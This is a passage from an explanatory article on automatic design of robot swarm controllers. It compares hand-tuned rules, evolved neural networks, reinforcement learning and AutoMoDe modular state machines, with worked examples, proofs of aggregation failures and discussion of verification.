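where r is the stationary robot's radius, 3.7 cm. Each spin therefore takes about 214 cm² off the squared distance. Starting from 50 cm, the first spin brings the centre to 47.8 cm. Gauci and colleagues count the robots as aggregated at 21.85 cm, which takes ten spins at most. One lap of the circle lasts 8.4 seconds, so the robots meet within about 84 seconds.

Vásárhelyi and colleagues give ranges in which each parameter of the drone flock's controller tends to work. They don't give a rigorous analysis of stability, which they describe as difficult with eleven parameters.

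### What the analysis found

Gauci and colleagues also gave a proof that two moving robots always meet. Steinberg and Solovey (2025), in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, found a gap in this proof. Two robots can follow each other around the same circle, each always outside the other's line of sight. In 10,000 simulations from random starting positions, 4.24% of the pairs failed to meet.

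Because the controller is so small, Steinberg and Solovey could find the cause of the failure and suggest a repair. They made the circle too small for two robots to fit on it, and every simulated pair met. They have no proof for that version, but they have one for another controller, in which a robot spins until it sees the other and then drives straight at it. This is the intuitive rule that did worse in the search with ten robots, so a controller that is proven to work for two robots can still be a poor choice for ten.

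*Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* (2021), by Daymude, Harasha and colleagues, proves that any group of more than three robots can get stuck if their motion is perfectly regular. In the proof, the robots are placed in pairs, back to back. Neither robot in a pair sees another robot, so both try to reverse, block each other, and the pairs never come together. On real e-pucks, wheel slip and collisions free the robots. In simulation, small random errors hardly slowed the gathering, while large ones often prevented it within the five minutes allowed.

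Steinberg and Solovey proved that no controller of this type can gather every number of robots from every starting position. They sorted the controllers into 36 categories and found a starting arrangement that makes each category fail. Their proof also assumes no noise and no wheel slip. When they added noise and slip to simulations that started with one robot inside a ring of others, some runs still failed.

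The physical experiments look much better than these results might suggest. In 27 of the 30 trials with forty e-pucks, all the robots had formed one cluster after 15 minutes. In two of the other trials, one robot remained outside the cluster. In the third, the robots formed clusters of 25 and 15, which merged when the experimenters let them run for about three more minutes. In simulation, Gauci and colleagues ran 100 trials at each of ten swarm sizes, up to 1,000 robots, and every trial ended in a single cluster.

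The trials suggest that the swarm will usually gather from scattered positions, but the proofs show that this can't be guaranteed for every start. The proofs also show which starting positions to test, such as back-to-back pairs, which random placement would rarely produce.

### What the author can explain

Someone who writes a controller by hand knows what each rule is for, and that knowledge remains useful after an algorithm has tuned the parameters. Vásárhelyi and colleagues could make their flock safer by strengthening repulsion because they knew what repulsion did. A neural network rarely has such an obvious parameter to change.

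The designers could not predict the flock's behaviour from the rules they had written. In an empty square arena, the drones usually settled into circling or flying back and forth along a diagonal, although no rule specified either pattern. Obstacles broke up both patterns. Contrary to the designers' intuition, the search favoured gentle repulsion that starts far out over strong repulsion at close range. Vásárhelyi and colleagues warn that larger flocks could press together dangerously at the walls, and that anyone who transfers the controller to another vehicle needs substantial experience with it.

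Gauci and colleagues learned how their clusters merge by watching them. A robot on the edge that sees no other cluster tends to reverse along the edge until it reaches a side where it can see one. As many robots do this, the whole cluster slowly moves towards its neighbour. *A Minimalistic Approach to Segregation in Robot Swarms* (2019) describes a similar discovery in simulation, where a grid search over six wheel speeds found a rule that makes robots turn away from their own kind when they see it and turn the other way when they don't. The robots zigzag towards their own kind and form rotating rings. In both cases, the researchers explained the rule only after a search had found it.

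### Military swarms

Perdix is a US military swarm of small fixed-wing drones. As of 2018, Vásárhelyi and colleagues could find no public details of how the drones were controlled, how they communicated or whether they avoided collisions. They cite a Department of Defense press release from January 2017, according to which 103 autonomous drones performed adaptive formation flying. From the published video, they infer that the drones received a set of targets, chose one collectively and then flew to it individually.

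The press release therefore doesn't establish whether people wrote the rules, an algorithm tuned them, or an algorithm produced the whole controller. Flying in formation is also weak evidence of swarm behaviour, because Intel and the Chinese company Ehang had by then each flown more than 1,000 drones in light shows using preprogrammed paths or central control.

Vásárhyelyi and colleagues cite a 2017 thesis by A. Pospischil at the US Naval Postgraduate School on a swarm of 50 fixed-wing drones. These drones had no explicit mechanism for avoiding collisions and flew at different altitudes, so their separation is no evidence that the controller could keep them apart at a single altitude, as the controller for the 30 quadcopters had to do.

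## Evolving or training a neural network controller

In neuroevolution, an algorithm sets every number in the network. Nobody writes any rules, whereas people wrote the drone flock's rules and an algorithm tuned the numbers in them.

### EvoStick step by step

Francesca and colleagues gave every setting of EvoStick a fixed value so that they could compare other methods against it. Its 24 inputs are the eight proximity readings, the eight light readings, the three ground readings and five values that summarise the neighbouring robots. Each input connects directly to both wheels, which takes 48 weights. A constant input, called the bias, adds one more weight per wheel. All 50 weights lie between −5 and 5.

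The search for good weights runs as follows:

1. EvoStick generates 100 networks with random weights.
2. It runs each network ten times in the ARGoS simulator and scores the runs.
3. It keeps the best 20 networks unchanged.
4. It fills the other 80 places with altered copies of those 20. In each copy, it adds a random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. About two thirds of these changes are smaller than 1.
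5. It returns to step 2 until it reaches a preset number of generations. It then simulates the last population again and selects the network with the highest average score.

One generation takes 100 × 10 = 1,000 simulation runs, so the 200,000 runs that Francesca and colleagues allowed are enough for about 200 generations. At 120 seconds each, the runs add up to about nine months of simulated time. A cluster with 400 processor cores completed them in roughly two hours and 20 minutes.

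The extra simulations at the end reduce the risk of choosing a network that was just lucky. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a network's quality, and the top-ranked network probably had easier starting positions than most.

### From sensor readings to wheel speeds

To set a wheel's speed, the network multiplies each reading by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum s into a speed. The following example, with invented weights, assumes a common conversion, the logistic function, scaled to the e-puck's range:

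speed = 0.32 / (1 + e^(−s)) − 0.16 m/s.

A robot stands on grey floor with a lamp ahead to its right and no obstacle or other robot in range. One light sensor reads 0.8, each of the three ground sensors reads 0.5 (black is 0 and white is 1), and every other reading is zero. The table gives the sum of the three ground sensors' weights.

| Input | Reading | Left weight | Added to left sum | Right weight | Added to right sum |
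|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Light, front right | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Ground | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Sum | | | 2.4 | | 0.4 |

The left wheel turns at 0.13 m/s and the right wheel at 0.03 m/s, so the robot curves to the right, towards the lamp. A tenth of a second later, it has moved slightly, the readings have changed and the network calculates new speeds.

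This network has no memory, so the same readings always produce the same speeds. It also has trouble keeping the robot still, because a wheel stops only when its sum is exactly zero, and any change in the light or the neighbours shifts that sum unless the weights on those inputs are zero. An EvoStick network therefore cannot always follow the rule "stop on black", although a person could write that rule in one line. At best, it can keep the robot on the disc by making it turn slowly or drive in small circles.

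### CMA-ES, xNES and NEAT

More advanced algorithms change how the search picks new candidates or what kind of network it can build. Hasselmann and colleagues compared three of them with EvoStick, giving each the same 200,000 simulation runs.

CMA-ES, which also tuned the drone flock, describes the whole population by an average and a covariance matrix instead of copying individual networks. The matrix records how much each weight varies and which weights tend to vary together. For 50 weights, it has 1,275 separate entries. In the example above, raising the left light weight by 1 and lowering the left bias by 0.8 leaves the left wheel's speed unchanged. EvoStick alters the two weights independently, so most of its copies upset this balance. CMA-ES can learn from successful candidates that the two should change together, and it then draws its next candidates accordingly.

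xNES also searches with an average and a covariance matrix. It derives all its updates from one principle, which is to shift the distribution in the direction that should raise the expected score fastest. CMA-ES uses several separate update rules, and some researchers prefer xNES for that reason.

Hasselmann's team ran both algorithms on networks like EvoStick's and on larger ones with about 350 weights. The larger networks have a hidden layer, a set of nodes between the inputs and the wheels. This layer lets a network respond to combinations of readings, such as black floor together with many neighbours, which a single weighted sum cannot isolate.

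NEAT changes a network's wiring as well as its weights. It can start with no connections and add nodes and connections by mutation. Since a new connection usually lowers the score at first, NEAT groups similar networks into species, which gives a new design time to improve before it competes with the whole population. One of the settings Hasselmann and colleagues tried allowed loops in the wiring, which give the network a simple memory.

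None of this brought a relevant improvement over EvoStick on the five missions tested, even in simulation, and the small differences in simulation disappeared on real robots. The missions may have been too simple to need a hidden layer or memory. For missions like these, a more sophisticated search algorithm is therefore not a good reason to trust a controller more.

### Training with step-by-step rewards

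In the gathering mission, 20 robots make 1,200 decisions each, and EvoStick reduces all 24,000 decisions to one score. Reinforcement learning uses more of this information by giving rewards during the run and estimating which actions led to them.

Under PPO, which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, the network outputs a probability for each action, and the robot picks one at random according to those probabilities. The algorithm records the readings, the action and the reward at every step. It then calculates each action's advantage A, which is how much more reward followed than a second network had predicted for that situation. Because the controller is a formula, calculus gives the gradient, which is the direction to move each weight to make an action more or less likely. EvoStick works without a gradient, by changing the weights at random and keeping the changes that score well.

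Large steps along the gradient can ruin a controller that worked, so PPO limits them. For each action, it calculates r, the new probability divided by the old one, and adjusts the weights to increase the average of

min(r · A, c · A),

where c is r restricted to a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of 2. Raising the probability to 0.6 makes r equal to 1.2 and the result 2.4. Raising it to 0.7 still gives 2.4, so the algorithm gains nothing by going further until it has collected new experience.

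This works best when rewards come soon after the actions that earned them. In the mission where robots form a connected network, the swarm gets its score only at the end, so the algorithm has to determine which of thousands of earlier movements mattered. A reward for the whole swarm also does not show which robot earned it. Designers can reward each robot separately, but then they have to decide what a single robot should do, which automatic design was supposed to avoid.

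Reinforcement learning has nevertheless worked on real swarms. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which Batra and colleagues used PPO to train simulated drones to fly in formation and avoid moving obstacles. They then transferred the trained networks to several small real drones. Such transfers were still unusual two years later. In his 2023 review, Kuckling picked out three swarm studies that used multi-agent reinforcement learning, and two of them had stayed in simulation.

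### The first evolved swarms

Early research in evolutionary robotics concentrated almost exclusively on single robots, as Quinn, Smith and colleagues (2002) noted in *Evolving Formation Movement for a Homogeneous Multi-Robot System*. They evolved neural networks for small teams of identical robots that had to move in formation from random starting positions, using only infrared sensors.

*Evolving controllers for a homogeneous system of physical robots* (Quinn, Smith and colleagues, 2003) describes a team of robots that moved in formation, all running the same evolved neural network. The robots took on distinct roles and kept them. Since their networks were identical, the roles had to come from differences in what each robot had sensed. Quinn and colleagues chose evolution because they could not see how to divide the problem into smaller design tasks when its parts depended so heavily on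 one another.

At about the same time, the European SWARM-BOTS project was building s-bots, small mobile robots that can grip one another to form a larger machine called a swarm-bot. In *Evolving Aggregation Behaviors in a Swarm of Robots*, Trianni, Groß and colleagues (2003) evolved controllers that bring separate s-bots together, and tested them in a 3D simulation. Once connected, the robots have to move as one. According to the project's page on *Coordinated motion*, each robot's tracks start pointing in a random direction, so the robots have to settle on a common direction before they can travel fast and straight.

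In *Evolution of collective behaviour*, Baldassarre, Nolfi and Parisi (2003) evolved a controller for this task with four s-bots connected in a line. The same controller also worked in swarm-bots with other sizes, shapes and types of link. The robots avoided obstacles, both individually and as a group. They also pushed and pulled objects, although the controller had not been evolved for this.

Dorigo, Trianni and colleagues (2004), in *Evolving self-organizing behaviors for a swarmbot*, likewise found that evolved controllers for aggregation and coordinated motion remained effective in larger groups. They evolved the controllers in a simplified simulator and then tested them in a more detailed one, which their colleagues had checked against the real s-bots. The results therefore show that the controllers could still work in a different simulator. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real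 Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) describes later outdoor tests with the boats near Lisbon, whose networks were evolved with NEAT and performed about as well on the water as in simulation.

### Cameras instead of distance sensors

Much of the newest work remains in simulation. *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (2026) studies transfer from one simulator to another. Díez and Aznar also worked entirely in simulation, and their next priority is to test on real robots. Kraus and Kuckling used real robots in 2026, but only three.

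In Díez and Aznar's study, robots explore a university corridor with one camera each and do not communicate. An image network compresses each 64-by-64-pixel picture into 32 numbers. A controller network with 3,704 weights then outputs a command to drive forward, turn left, turn right or stop. Díez and Aznar first trained the controller on 45,225 simulated images labelled with the correct command, so that a single robot could avoid walls, and then used evolution to adapt it to a swarm of four.

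One method combines evolution with reinforcement learning. At every step, a robot earns 5 points for driving forward and 0.5 for turning, and loses 1 for stopping and 10 for a collision. The algorithm adds up these rewards and uses the total as an evolutionary score, rather than calculating a gradient from them. The search lasted 2,000 generations of 32 candidates, with one run per candidate.

Díez and Aznar compared CMA-ES with the simpler cross-entropy method. In its best version, the cross-entropy method takes the top nine candidates, calculates the average and spread of each weight among them, and draws the next 32 candidates from that distribution. It also adds randomness that fades out over the first 500 generations. Unlike CMA-ES, it does not model how weights vary together.

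Their baseline was a simple rule that steers a robot away from anything its LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, detects. The table shows the average number of corridor sections the robots visited in 100 trials.

| Test | LiDAR rule | Cross-entropy method | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corridor | 20.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Original corridor, 15% sensor noise | 19.6 | 20.0 | 9.8 |
| New corridor with a corner | 24.8 | 21.5 | 18.4 |
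| New corridor with an intersection | 20.4 | 21.6 | 18.5 |
| New corridor with a narrow passage | 31.2 | 22.5 | 13.2 |
| Narrow passage, 16 robots | 33.0 | 27.8 | 22.6 |

Díez and Aznar describe their best camera controller as statistically comparable to the LiDAR rule. This is true in some tests, but the LiDAR rule explored significantly more in two of the three new corridors and with swarms of 2, 8 and 16 robots. The camera swarm used about 31% less energy on average, not counting the power needed to run the image network. It also had fewer collisions between robots, although with 16 robots in the corridor, at least one was in a collision about 16% of the time.

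The advantage of the cross-entropy method over CMA-ES is hard to interpret because the two algorithms started with different amounts of randomness and only CMA-ES had a penalty on large weights. Díez and Aznar present one trained controller for each setting, so chance differences in training may account for part of the gap. In addition, 32 candidates per generation may be too few for CMA-ES to estimate a covariance matrix for 3,704 weights, which has nearly seven million entries.

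They also claim that evolution outperforms gradient methods such as PPO under these conditions, but they did not test PPO. They argue that a comparison would be unfair because PPO would cope badly with such limited sensing, a prediction that an experiment could have checked.

### Why the weights explain so little

*Efficiently Evolving Swarm Behaviors Using Grammatical Evolution With PPA-style Behavior Trees* (2022) states that neural networks tend to be "data-hungry and not transparent". The lack of transparency is puzzling at first, because anyone can use an EvoStick network's 50 weights to calculate exactly what it will do with any set of sensor readings.

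One difficulty is that a weight has no meaning on its own, because its effect depends on all the other readings and weights. In the worked example, when the robot moves from grey floor to black with the lamp in view, its gentle right turn becomes a sharp one, with the right wheel running slowly backwards. Without the lamp, the same change of floor turns a slight left curve into a straight line. A person who looked only at the ground weights could not say what the robot does on black.

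Hidden layers make this worse, because two hidden nodes can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the robot's behavior. With 13 hidden nodes, more than six billion different lists of weights describe the same controller.

The larger difficulty is that a swarm's behaviour also depends on things outside the network. The network's output moves the robot, the movement changes what the robot senses, and those readings determine the next output. Each robot also appears in its neighbours' readings, and walls and friction affect where the robots end up. The roles in Quinn's teams arose in this loop, so nobody could find a leader by searching the weights. Even the aggregation controller, which has only four numbers and a rule that fits in one sentence, took geometry and simulation to explain.

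### Working out an evolved strategy

Researchers can sometimes work backwards from the behaviour to a rule. *Spiking Neural Networks as a Controller for Emergent Swarm Agents* (2024) studied milling, in which robots drive together in a ring. The researchers already had a readable rule that produces milling. A robot turns slightly left, out of the circle, when it sees something ahead, and otherwise turns right, into the circle.

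*Spiking Neural Networks as a Controller for Emergent Swarm Agents* then evolved a spiking neural network for the same task. Each node in such a network builds up charge and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. To find out how the best network worked, the researchers watched the simulation next to a live display of one robot's network, which showed what the robot could see, the charge in each node and how the output nodes contributed to its speed and turning. They concluded that the evolved robots appeared to work similarly to the readable rule, except that they circled counter-clockwise.

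This explanation is plausible but incomplete, and the researchers did not do a full analysis. In their picture of the evolved mill, every robot has another in view, so the picture shows only half of the rule. One could check the other half by blanking the sensor for various lengths of time and recording how the robot turns. The lengths need to vary because charge left over from earlier readings can affect the next action.

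The comparison was possible because the robots sensed very little and a known rule was available. An EvoStick network has 24 inputs. Even if each input had only two possible values, a complete check would have to cover almost 17 million combinations, and it still would not show how robots affect one another.

Most explanations of evolved swarms rely on observation alone. In *Learning NEAT Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2023), robots that had to spread out seemed to move away from close neighbours. That fairly summarises the runs the researchers watched, but the network may behave differently in situations that those runs didn't include.

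### What evolution needs from the designer

Supporters of neuroevolution accept this opacity in return for the method's generality, which even Hasselmann and colleagues acknowledge. Neuroevolution can also find solutions where a designer would hardly know how to begin. Kuckling cites a swarm of 14 simulated robots that had to move towards higher values of some quantity, such as brighter light. Each robot could measure the value only at its own position, so it could not tell in which direction the value rose, and the robots could not communicate. Evolution still found a controller that enabled the group to follow the gradient.

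*Environment induced emergence of collective behaviour in evolving swarms with limited sensing* (2022), which describes this experiment, lists "no prior bias on the possible behaviours" as one reason for using a neural network. The robots had a reservoir network, in which the internal connections stay fixed and evolution adjusts only the output weights, so the search is much smaller.

Evolved controllers can also compete with hand-written rules. *Learning NEAT Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* reports five simulated comparisons. The evolved swarm had the higher average score in three and the hand-designed swarm in two. The evolved swarms did best at getting over a wall and worst at surrounding a target. Each comparison used only one hand-written rule, so the result depends heavily on how good that rule was.

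Neural networks do bring some prior bias, because someone chooses the inputs, the wiring and the score, and those choices exclude some behaviours. EvoStick's trouble with stopping is an example. Harder tasks usually require more from the designer. Díez and Aznar supplied labelled images, a controller that could already avoid walls and training runs that grew from under three minutes to 25. They also tuned the rewards by trial and error. Relaxing the penalty for collisions made the robots drive recklessly, a small penalty for stopping made them stand still, and too large a reward for turning made them spin on the spot.

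## Assembling a controller from ready-made behaviours

AutoMoDe, short for automatic modular design, also relies on human knowledge, but experts supply it before anyone has stated a mission. They write the modules for one type of robot, and the modules' code then stays the same across missions.

The argument that modules leave the search less room to exploit quirks of the simulator comes from statistics. A very flexible curve can pass through every point of a small, noisy sample and still predict new points badly, because it has fitted the noise. A straight line fits the sample less closely but often predicts better. *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees as a control architecture* (Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues, 2020) applies the same reasoning to controllers. Neural networks are like the flexible curve, and combinations of ready-made modules are closer to the straight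 line.

### Six behaviours and six conditions

Vanilla was the first AutoMoDe method, and Chocolate is its successor. Both build controllers for the e-puck from the same twelve modules.

| Behaviour | What the robot does | Adjustable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Drives straight, and turns on the spot for a random time when an obstacle is in front | Longest turn, 0 to 100 steps |
| Stop | Stands still | None |
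| Phototaxis | Drives towards the light | None |
| Anti-phototaxis | Drives away from the light | None |
| Attraction | Drives towards its neighbours | Strength α, 1 to 5 |
| Repulsion | Drives away from its neighbours | Strength α, 1 to 5 |

| Condition | When it is true | Adjustable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Black floor | With probability β if the floor is black | β |
| Grey floor | With probability β if the floor is grey | β |
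| White floor | With probability β if the floor is white | β |
| Neighbour count | More often the more neighbours there are | Steepness η, 0 to 20; midpoint ξ, 0 to 10 |
| Inverted neighbour count | Less often the more neighbours there are | η and ξ |
| Fixed probability | With probability β, whatever the robot senses | β |

All the behaviours except "stop" include obstacle avoidance. If a robot is supposed to follow a light or its neighbours but detects none, it drives straight ahead.

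The neighbour-count condition is true with probability

z(n) = 1 / (1 + e^(η(ξ − n))),

where n is the number of robots in range. With η = 2 and ξ = 3, the probability is 12% for two neighbours, 50% for three and 88% for four. With η = 20, the condition is almost never true below three neighbours and almost always true above three. With η = 0, it is true half the time and the neighbours make no difference.

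### What happens in each step

A Vanilla or Chocolate controller has at most four states, each with one behaviour, and at most four transitions leading out of each state. A transition consists of a condition and the state to which it leads. Every 100 milliseconds, the controller goes through the same cycle:

1. It reads the sensors.
2. The behaviour of the active state sets the wheel speeds.
3. The controller checks the conditions on all transitions out of that state.
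4. If none is true, the state stays active. If at least one is true, the controller picks one of the true ones at random, and the state to which it leads is active in the next step.

Someone reading only the parameters can misjudge what the robot will do, because the controller chooses at random when several transition conditions are true. Suppose a state has a black-floor transition to "stop" with β = 1 and a fixed-probability transition to "exploration" with β = 0.5. On black floor, the first condition is always true and the second is true in half of all steps. When both are true, the controller picks each with equal probability. The robot therefore stops 75% of the time and starts exploring 25% of the time, although a reader might expect it always to stop because β = 1.

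The two-state machine from the gathering mission, which alternates between "attraction" and "stop", is easier to follow. The grey-floor transition out of "stop" only matters if the robot is no longer on the disc, for instance because another robot has pushed it off. On black floor, only the fixed probability of 0.25 applies, so the chance that a stop lasts exactly k steps is

0.75^(k − 1) × 0.25,

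and the mean of this distribution is 1 / 0.25 = 4 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

Each stop leads to one step of "attraction", so a robot on the disc moves in one step out of five on average. It would need about 19 seconds to cross the 0.6 m disc, compared with just under four if it moved continuously at its full speed of 0.16 m/s. As long as most of its neighbours are further in, it edges inwards and makes room for robots arriving behind it. This addresses the blocked edge that a simple "stop on black" rule produces.

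The fixed probability determines only the average length of a stop. About 6% of stops last longer than a second. Vanilla has no module that works as a timer. A designer who wanted robots to wait ten seconds could set β to 0.01, but more than a third of the waits would last longer than that and some would end almost immediately.

The active state also serves as a memory. Ligot and colleagues used a foraging mission in which 20 robots collect imaginary items from two black discs and bring them to a white nest with a lamp behind it. Most of Chocolate's controllers made the robots explore at random until they reached a black disc and then drive towards the light. On the grey floor between disc and nest, a robot senses the same things whether or not it is carrying an item, but it is in a different state. A controller with four states can store at most two bits about the robot's past, while an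 EvoStick network stores nothing.

### Selecting by race

Vanilla chooses a controller with an algorithm called F-Race, which stops spending simulations on a candidate once there is good evidence against it:

1. Vanilla draws a set of state machines at random from all those allowed.
2. It simulates every machine still in the race on a new test case, which is a new starting arrangement of the robots.
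3. It ranks the machines within each test case and applies the Friedman test, which checks whether the ranks differ more than chance would explain. It discards any machine that is significantly worse than at least one other.
4. It repeats the last two steps until one machine is left or the simulations run out.

In this invented race, four machines compete in the gathering mission. The table gives each score, with the rank in brackets.

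| Test case | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,100 (1) | 8,400 (2) | 6,000 (3) | 1,300 (4) |
| 2 | 8,200 (2) | 8,900 (1) | 7,500 (3) | 1,500 (4) |
| 3 | 9,600 (1) | 5,200 (3) | 6,800 (2) | 900 (4) |
| 4 | 2,100 (3) | 3,000 (1) | 2,400 (2) | 1,100 (4) |
| Rank total | 7 | 7 | 10 | 16 |

For k machines with rank totals R after N test cases, the Friedman statistic is

12 · ΣR² / (N · k · (k + 1)) − 3 · N · (k + 1).

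The test statistic is 7.0 after three cases and 8.1 after four. If the four machines were equally good, it would exceed 7.8 less than one time in 20, so the race discards nothing until the fourth case. It then compares the machines in pairs and drops the worse one if their rank totals differ by at least about 5.4. D is 9 behind A and B, so it drops out, while C is only 3 behind and stays. If C comes last of the remaining three in each of the next four cases, and A beats B in three of them, C drops out by the eighth case at the latest.

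EvoStick simulates each network ten times, even if the first few runs are very poor. F-Race avoids most of this wasted simulation when many candidates are bad, as randomly drawn machines usually are.

Ranks also keep easy test cases from dominating the comparison just because their scores are higher. But they hide the size of a failure. A and B are tied on rank after four cases, although A's average score is 875 points higher. Similarly, a machine that narrowly wins most test cases can survive the race even if it fails completely in a few. Whoever approves the winner should therefore also ask for its worst scores.

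Vanilla runs a single race, so its controller can only be as good as the best machine in the initial random draw. Chocolate uses Iterated F-Race, which runs several races in a row and generates most of the candidates for each later race by varying the survivors of the previous one. For example, if a survivor leaves "stop" with a probability of 0.25, the next race may include similar machines that leave it with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.35.

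Francesca and colleagues compared Vanilla and Chocolate on five missions, with 200,000 simulation runs for each design and ten runs on 20 real e-pucks for each controller. Chocolate was significantly better overall. Its lead was clear in the shelter mission and slight in gathering, and in coverage with forbidden areas the difference was less than two centimetres. Since the two methods share their modules, Chocolate's better search is the most plausible explanation. However, each method produced only one controller per mission, so a lucky or unlucky search could have influenced any single comparison.

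The search algorithm does not seem to explain why Vanilla did better than EvoStick. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2012), in *AutoMoDe*, tested this by using F-Race to set the weights of EvoStick's network. The resulting method, FnnStick, performed about as well as EvoStick in an aggregation mission and worse in foraging. F-Race is therefore not simply the stronger algorithm, but it may still suit state machines better than networks, where a random draw of 50 weights is unlikely to produce anything useful.

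### How many controllers remain

One might think that twelve modules and four states leave few controllers to choose from. In a machine with four states, each state can have any of six behaviours, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. Each transition can have any of six conditions. Under the rules set out by Kuckling, Stützle and Birattari (2020), in *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, no transition may lead back to the state it came from, so it has three possible destinations. That makes 18 options per transition. If every state has its full four transitions, the number of structures is

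6⁴ × 18¹⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²³.

Many of these are duplicates, because neither the order of a state's transitions nor the numbering of the states after the first affects the robot. Without the duplicates, more than 10¹⁶ structures remain, and each has parameters to set. Even if each of Chocolate's 200,000 simulation runs tested a different structure, the search would cover only about one in 10¹⁸ of the structures in the original count.

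Vanilla is therefore limited by what its modules can express. None of its behaviours makes a robot reverse around a circle, as the aggregation controller with four numbers does. An EvoStick network could produce this motion with little more than suitable bias weights. However, Vanilla can make a robot stand completely still, which EvoStick's network can hardly do.

A Chocolate controller can exploit a fault in the simulator only through the choice and timing of six kinds of hand-written movement. This gives it much less scope than a network that sets both wheels directly, which makes it more like the rigid curve than the flexible one. But if the simulator exaggerates how reliably robots detect each other, for example, the search may still settle on a neighbour-count threshold that real robots seldom reach.

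### Variants of the method

Since AutoMoDe separates the modules, the search and the architecture that connects the modules, researchers can replace one and keep the others. Maple, for instance, combines Chocolate's modules into behaviour trees, while other variants change only the search.

Kuckling and colleagues tried iterative improvement, a form of hill climbing. The algorithm starts with one machine, makes a random change and keeps the new version only if it scores better. The smallest changes affect a single parameter, such as the probability of leaving "stop". Larger ones replace a module. The two-state gathering machine has two behaviours and three conditions, each with five possible replacements, so replacing one module can produce 25 other machines. The largest changes add or remove states and transitions, or redirect transitions.

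Hill climbing can get stuck at a state machine that no single change improves, even if much better ones exist. Kuckling and colleagues found no sign that this is a serious problem in the search space and concluded that iterative improvement is a viable alternative to Iterated F-Race. *AutoMoDe-Pomodoro* (2022) returns to evolutionary algorithms to design the same kind of state machine and compares three ways of encoding one for mutation. It was partly meant to make modular design compatible with novelty search and with evolution run on the robots themselves.

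Other work extends what the robots can sense and signal. Gianduja, by Hasselmann, Robert and Birattari (2018), adds a single message to Chocolate. A robot either broadcasts the message or doesn't, and its neighbours can tell how many senders are nearby and in which direction. Nobody decides beforehand what the message means. If the search produces a controller in which robots on the black disc broadcast and the others drive towards them, the message means "the disc is here". In another mission, the same message might mean "keep away". The modules' documentation therefore doesn't give the meaning, and an approver has to work it out from each finished controller.

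TuttiFrutti gives the e-puck lights that display three colours and a camera that sees in all directions. According to Hasselmann and colleagues, the camera can distinguish six colours at up to about half a metre. The coloured lights are incompatible with ambient-light sensing, so the robot loses the input that phototaxis and anti-phototaxis need. *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots* uses Pistacchio, whose modules are adapted from TuttiFrutti's. Pistacchio keeps "exploration", "stop", the floor conditions and the fixed probability, and adds behaviours for following, avoiding and circling colours. Controllers are still limited to four states with four transitions each, and the search still uses Iterated F-Race.

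*AutoMoDe-Mate* applies automatic design to spatially organising behaviours, in which the arrangement of the robots matters.

Arlequin replaces the hand-written behaviours with neural networks. In *AutoMoDe-Arlequin*, Ligot, Hasselmann and Birattari (2020) evolved the networks once, without reference to any particular mission, and then had an algorithm combine them into state machines. In an earlier approach that Kuckling and colleagues describe, a person combined the evolved modules. The Arlequin team compared their method with Chocolate and EvoStick on two missions, foraging and gathering on either of two black areas, and they called the results promising but preliminary.

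Arlequin helps to separate two explanations for the poor performance of evolved networks on real robots. Networks may be unsuitable in themselves, or the trouble may come from evolving a single network for the whole mission. Putting networks into a state machine, as Arlequin does, should help substantially only in the second case. Hasselmann (2023) reports in his doctoral thesis that Arlequin outperformed neuroevolution and coped better with the reality gap, which supports the second explanation. His claim is only about neuroevolution, so it does not establish that evolved modules are as robust as hand-written ones.

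### Are the behaviours verified?

Experts wrote the behaviour modules that AutoMoDe assembles, and tested them in use. Kuckling and colleagues describe the modules as "manually implemented". Francesca and colleagues support them with experiments in which controllers assembled from them performed well in several missions. The modules are sometimes called "verified", but in engineering, formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property, either mathematically or by an exhaustive check of a model. Francesca and colleagues present no such proofs about the modules and discuss model checking as a separate way of designing swarms.

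Formally verifying the behaviours would be valuable, but only some of the proven properties would carry over to the assembled controller. Because exactly one behaviour sets the wheel speeds at each step, a proof that none of the six behaviours ever commands more than 0.12 m/s would hold for every controller built from them, whatever its transitions. The same reasoning applies to any limit on a robot's commands in a single step. It doesn't cover properties that involve several steps or several robots, which include most of what an approver cares about.

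Five of the behaviours contain obstacle avoidance. The e-puck's proximity sensors have a range of 3 cm, and the controller reads them every 0.1 seconds. A robot approaching a wall at 0.16 m/s moves 1.6 cm between readings, so it detects the wall at least once before touching it. Two robots driving straight at each other at that speed get 3.2 cm closer between readings, so they can collide before either detects the other. At the lower speed limit of 0.12 m/s, they get 2.4 cm closer, and may be only 6 mm apart when they first detect each other. Obstacle avoidance that passed every test against walls could therefore fail between robots, even with no error in the code.

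Ligot and colleagues note that robots collided during runs and could tip over, and that the experimenters set them upright again to prevent damage. These tests included EvoStick's networks as well as modular controllers, so they do not show how often the modules were at fault.

Correct modules can also form a useless controller for a single robot. Suppose a controller switches from phototaxis to anti-phototaxis when the floor is black, and back to phototaxis when the floor is grey. The robot drives towards the lamp until it reaches the black disc, then spends the rest of the mission moving back and forth across the disc's edge, even though every behaviour and condition works as described. The controller might even do well in a mission that rewards robots for staying near the edge, so whether it is correct depends on what the user wants.

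Other failures appear only in a group. In the two-state gathering machine, a robot leaves "attraction" only when it detects black floor. If several robots meet on grey floor, out of range of those on the disc, they attract each other and may stay there for the whole mission, even though each follows a sensible rule. Testing one robot would not reveal this, because a robot on its own drives straight until it meets an obstacle or finds the disc. The failure depends on the number of robots and their starting positions as well as on the code.

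Nobody could verify every possible combination of modules in advance, but only one goes onto the robots. An approver could have that combination checked after the search finishes, for example by model checking. The check would need a model of the arena and the other robots as well as the twelve modules.

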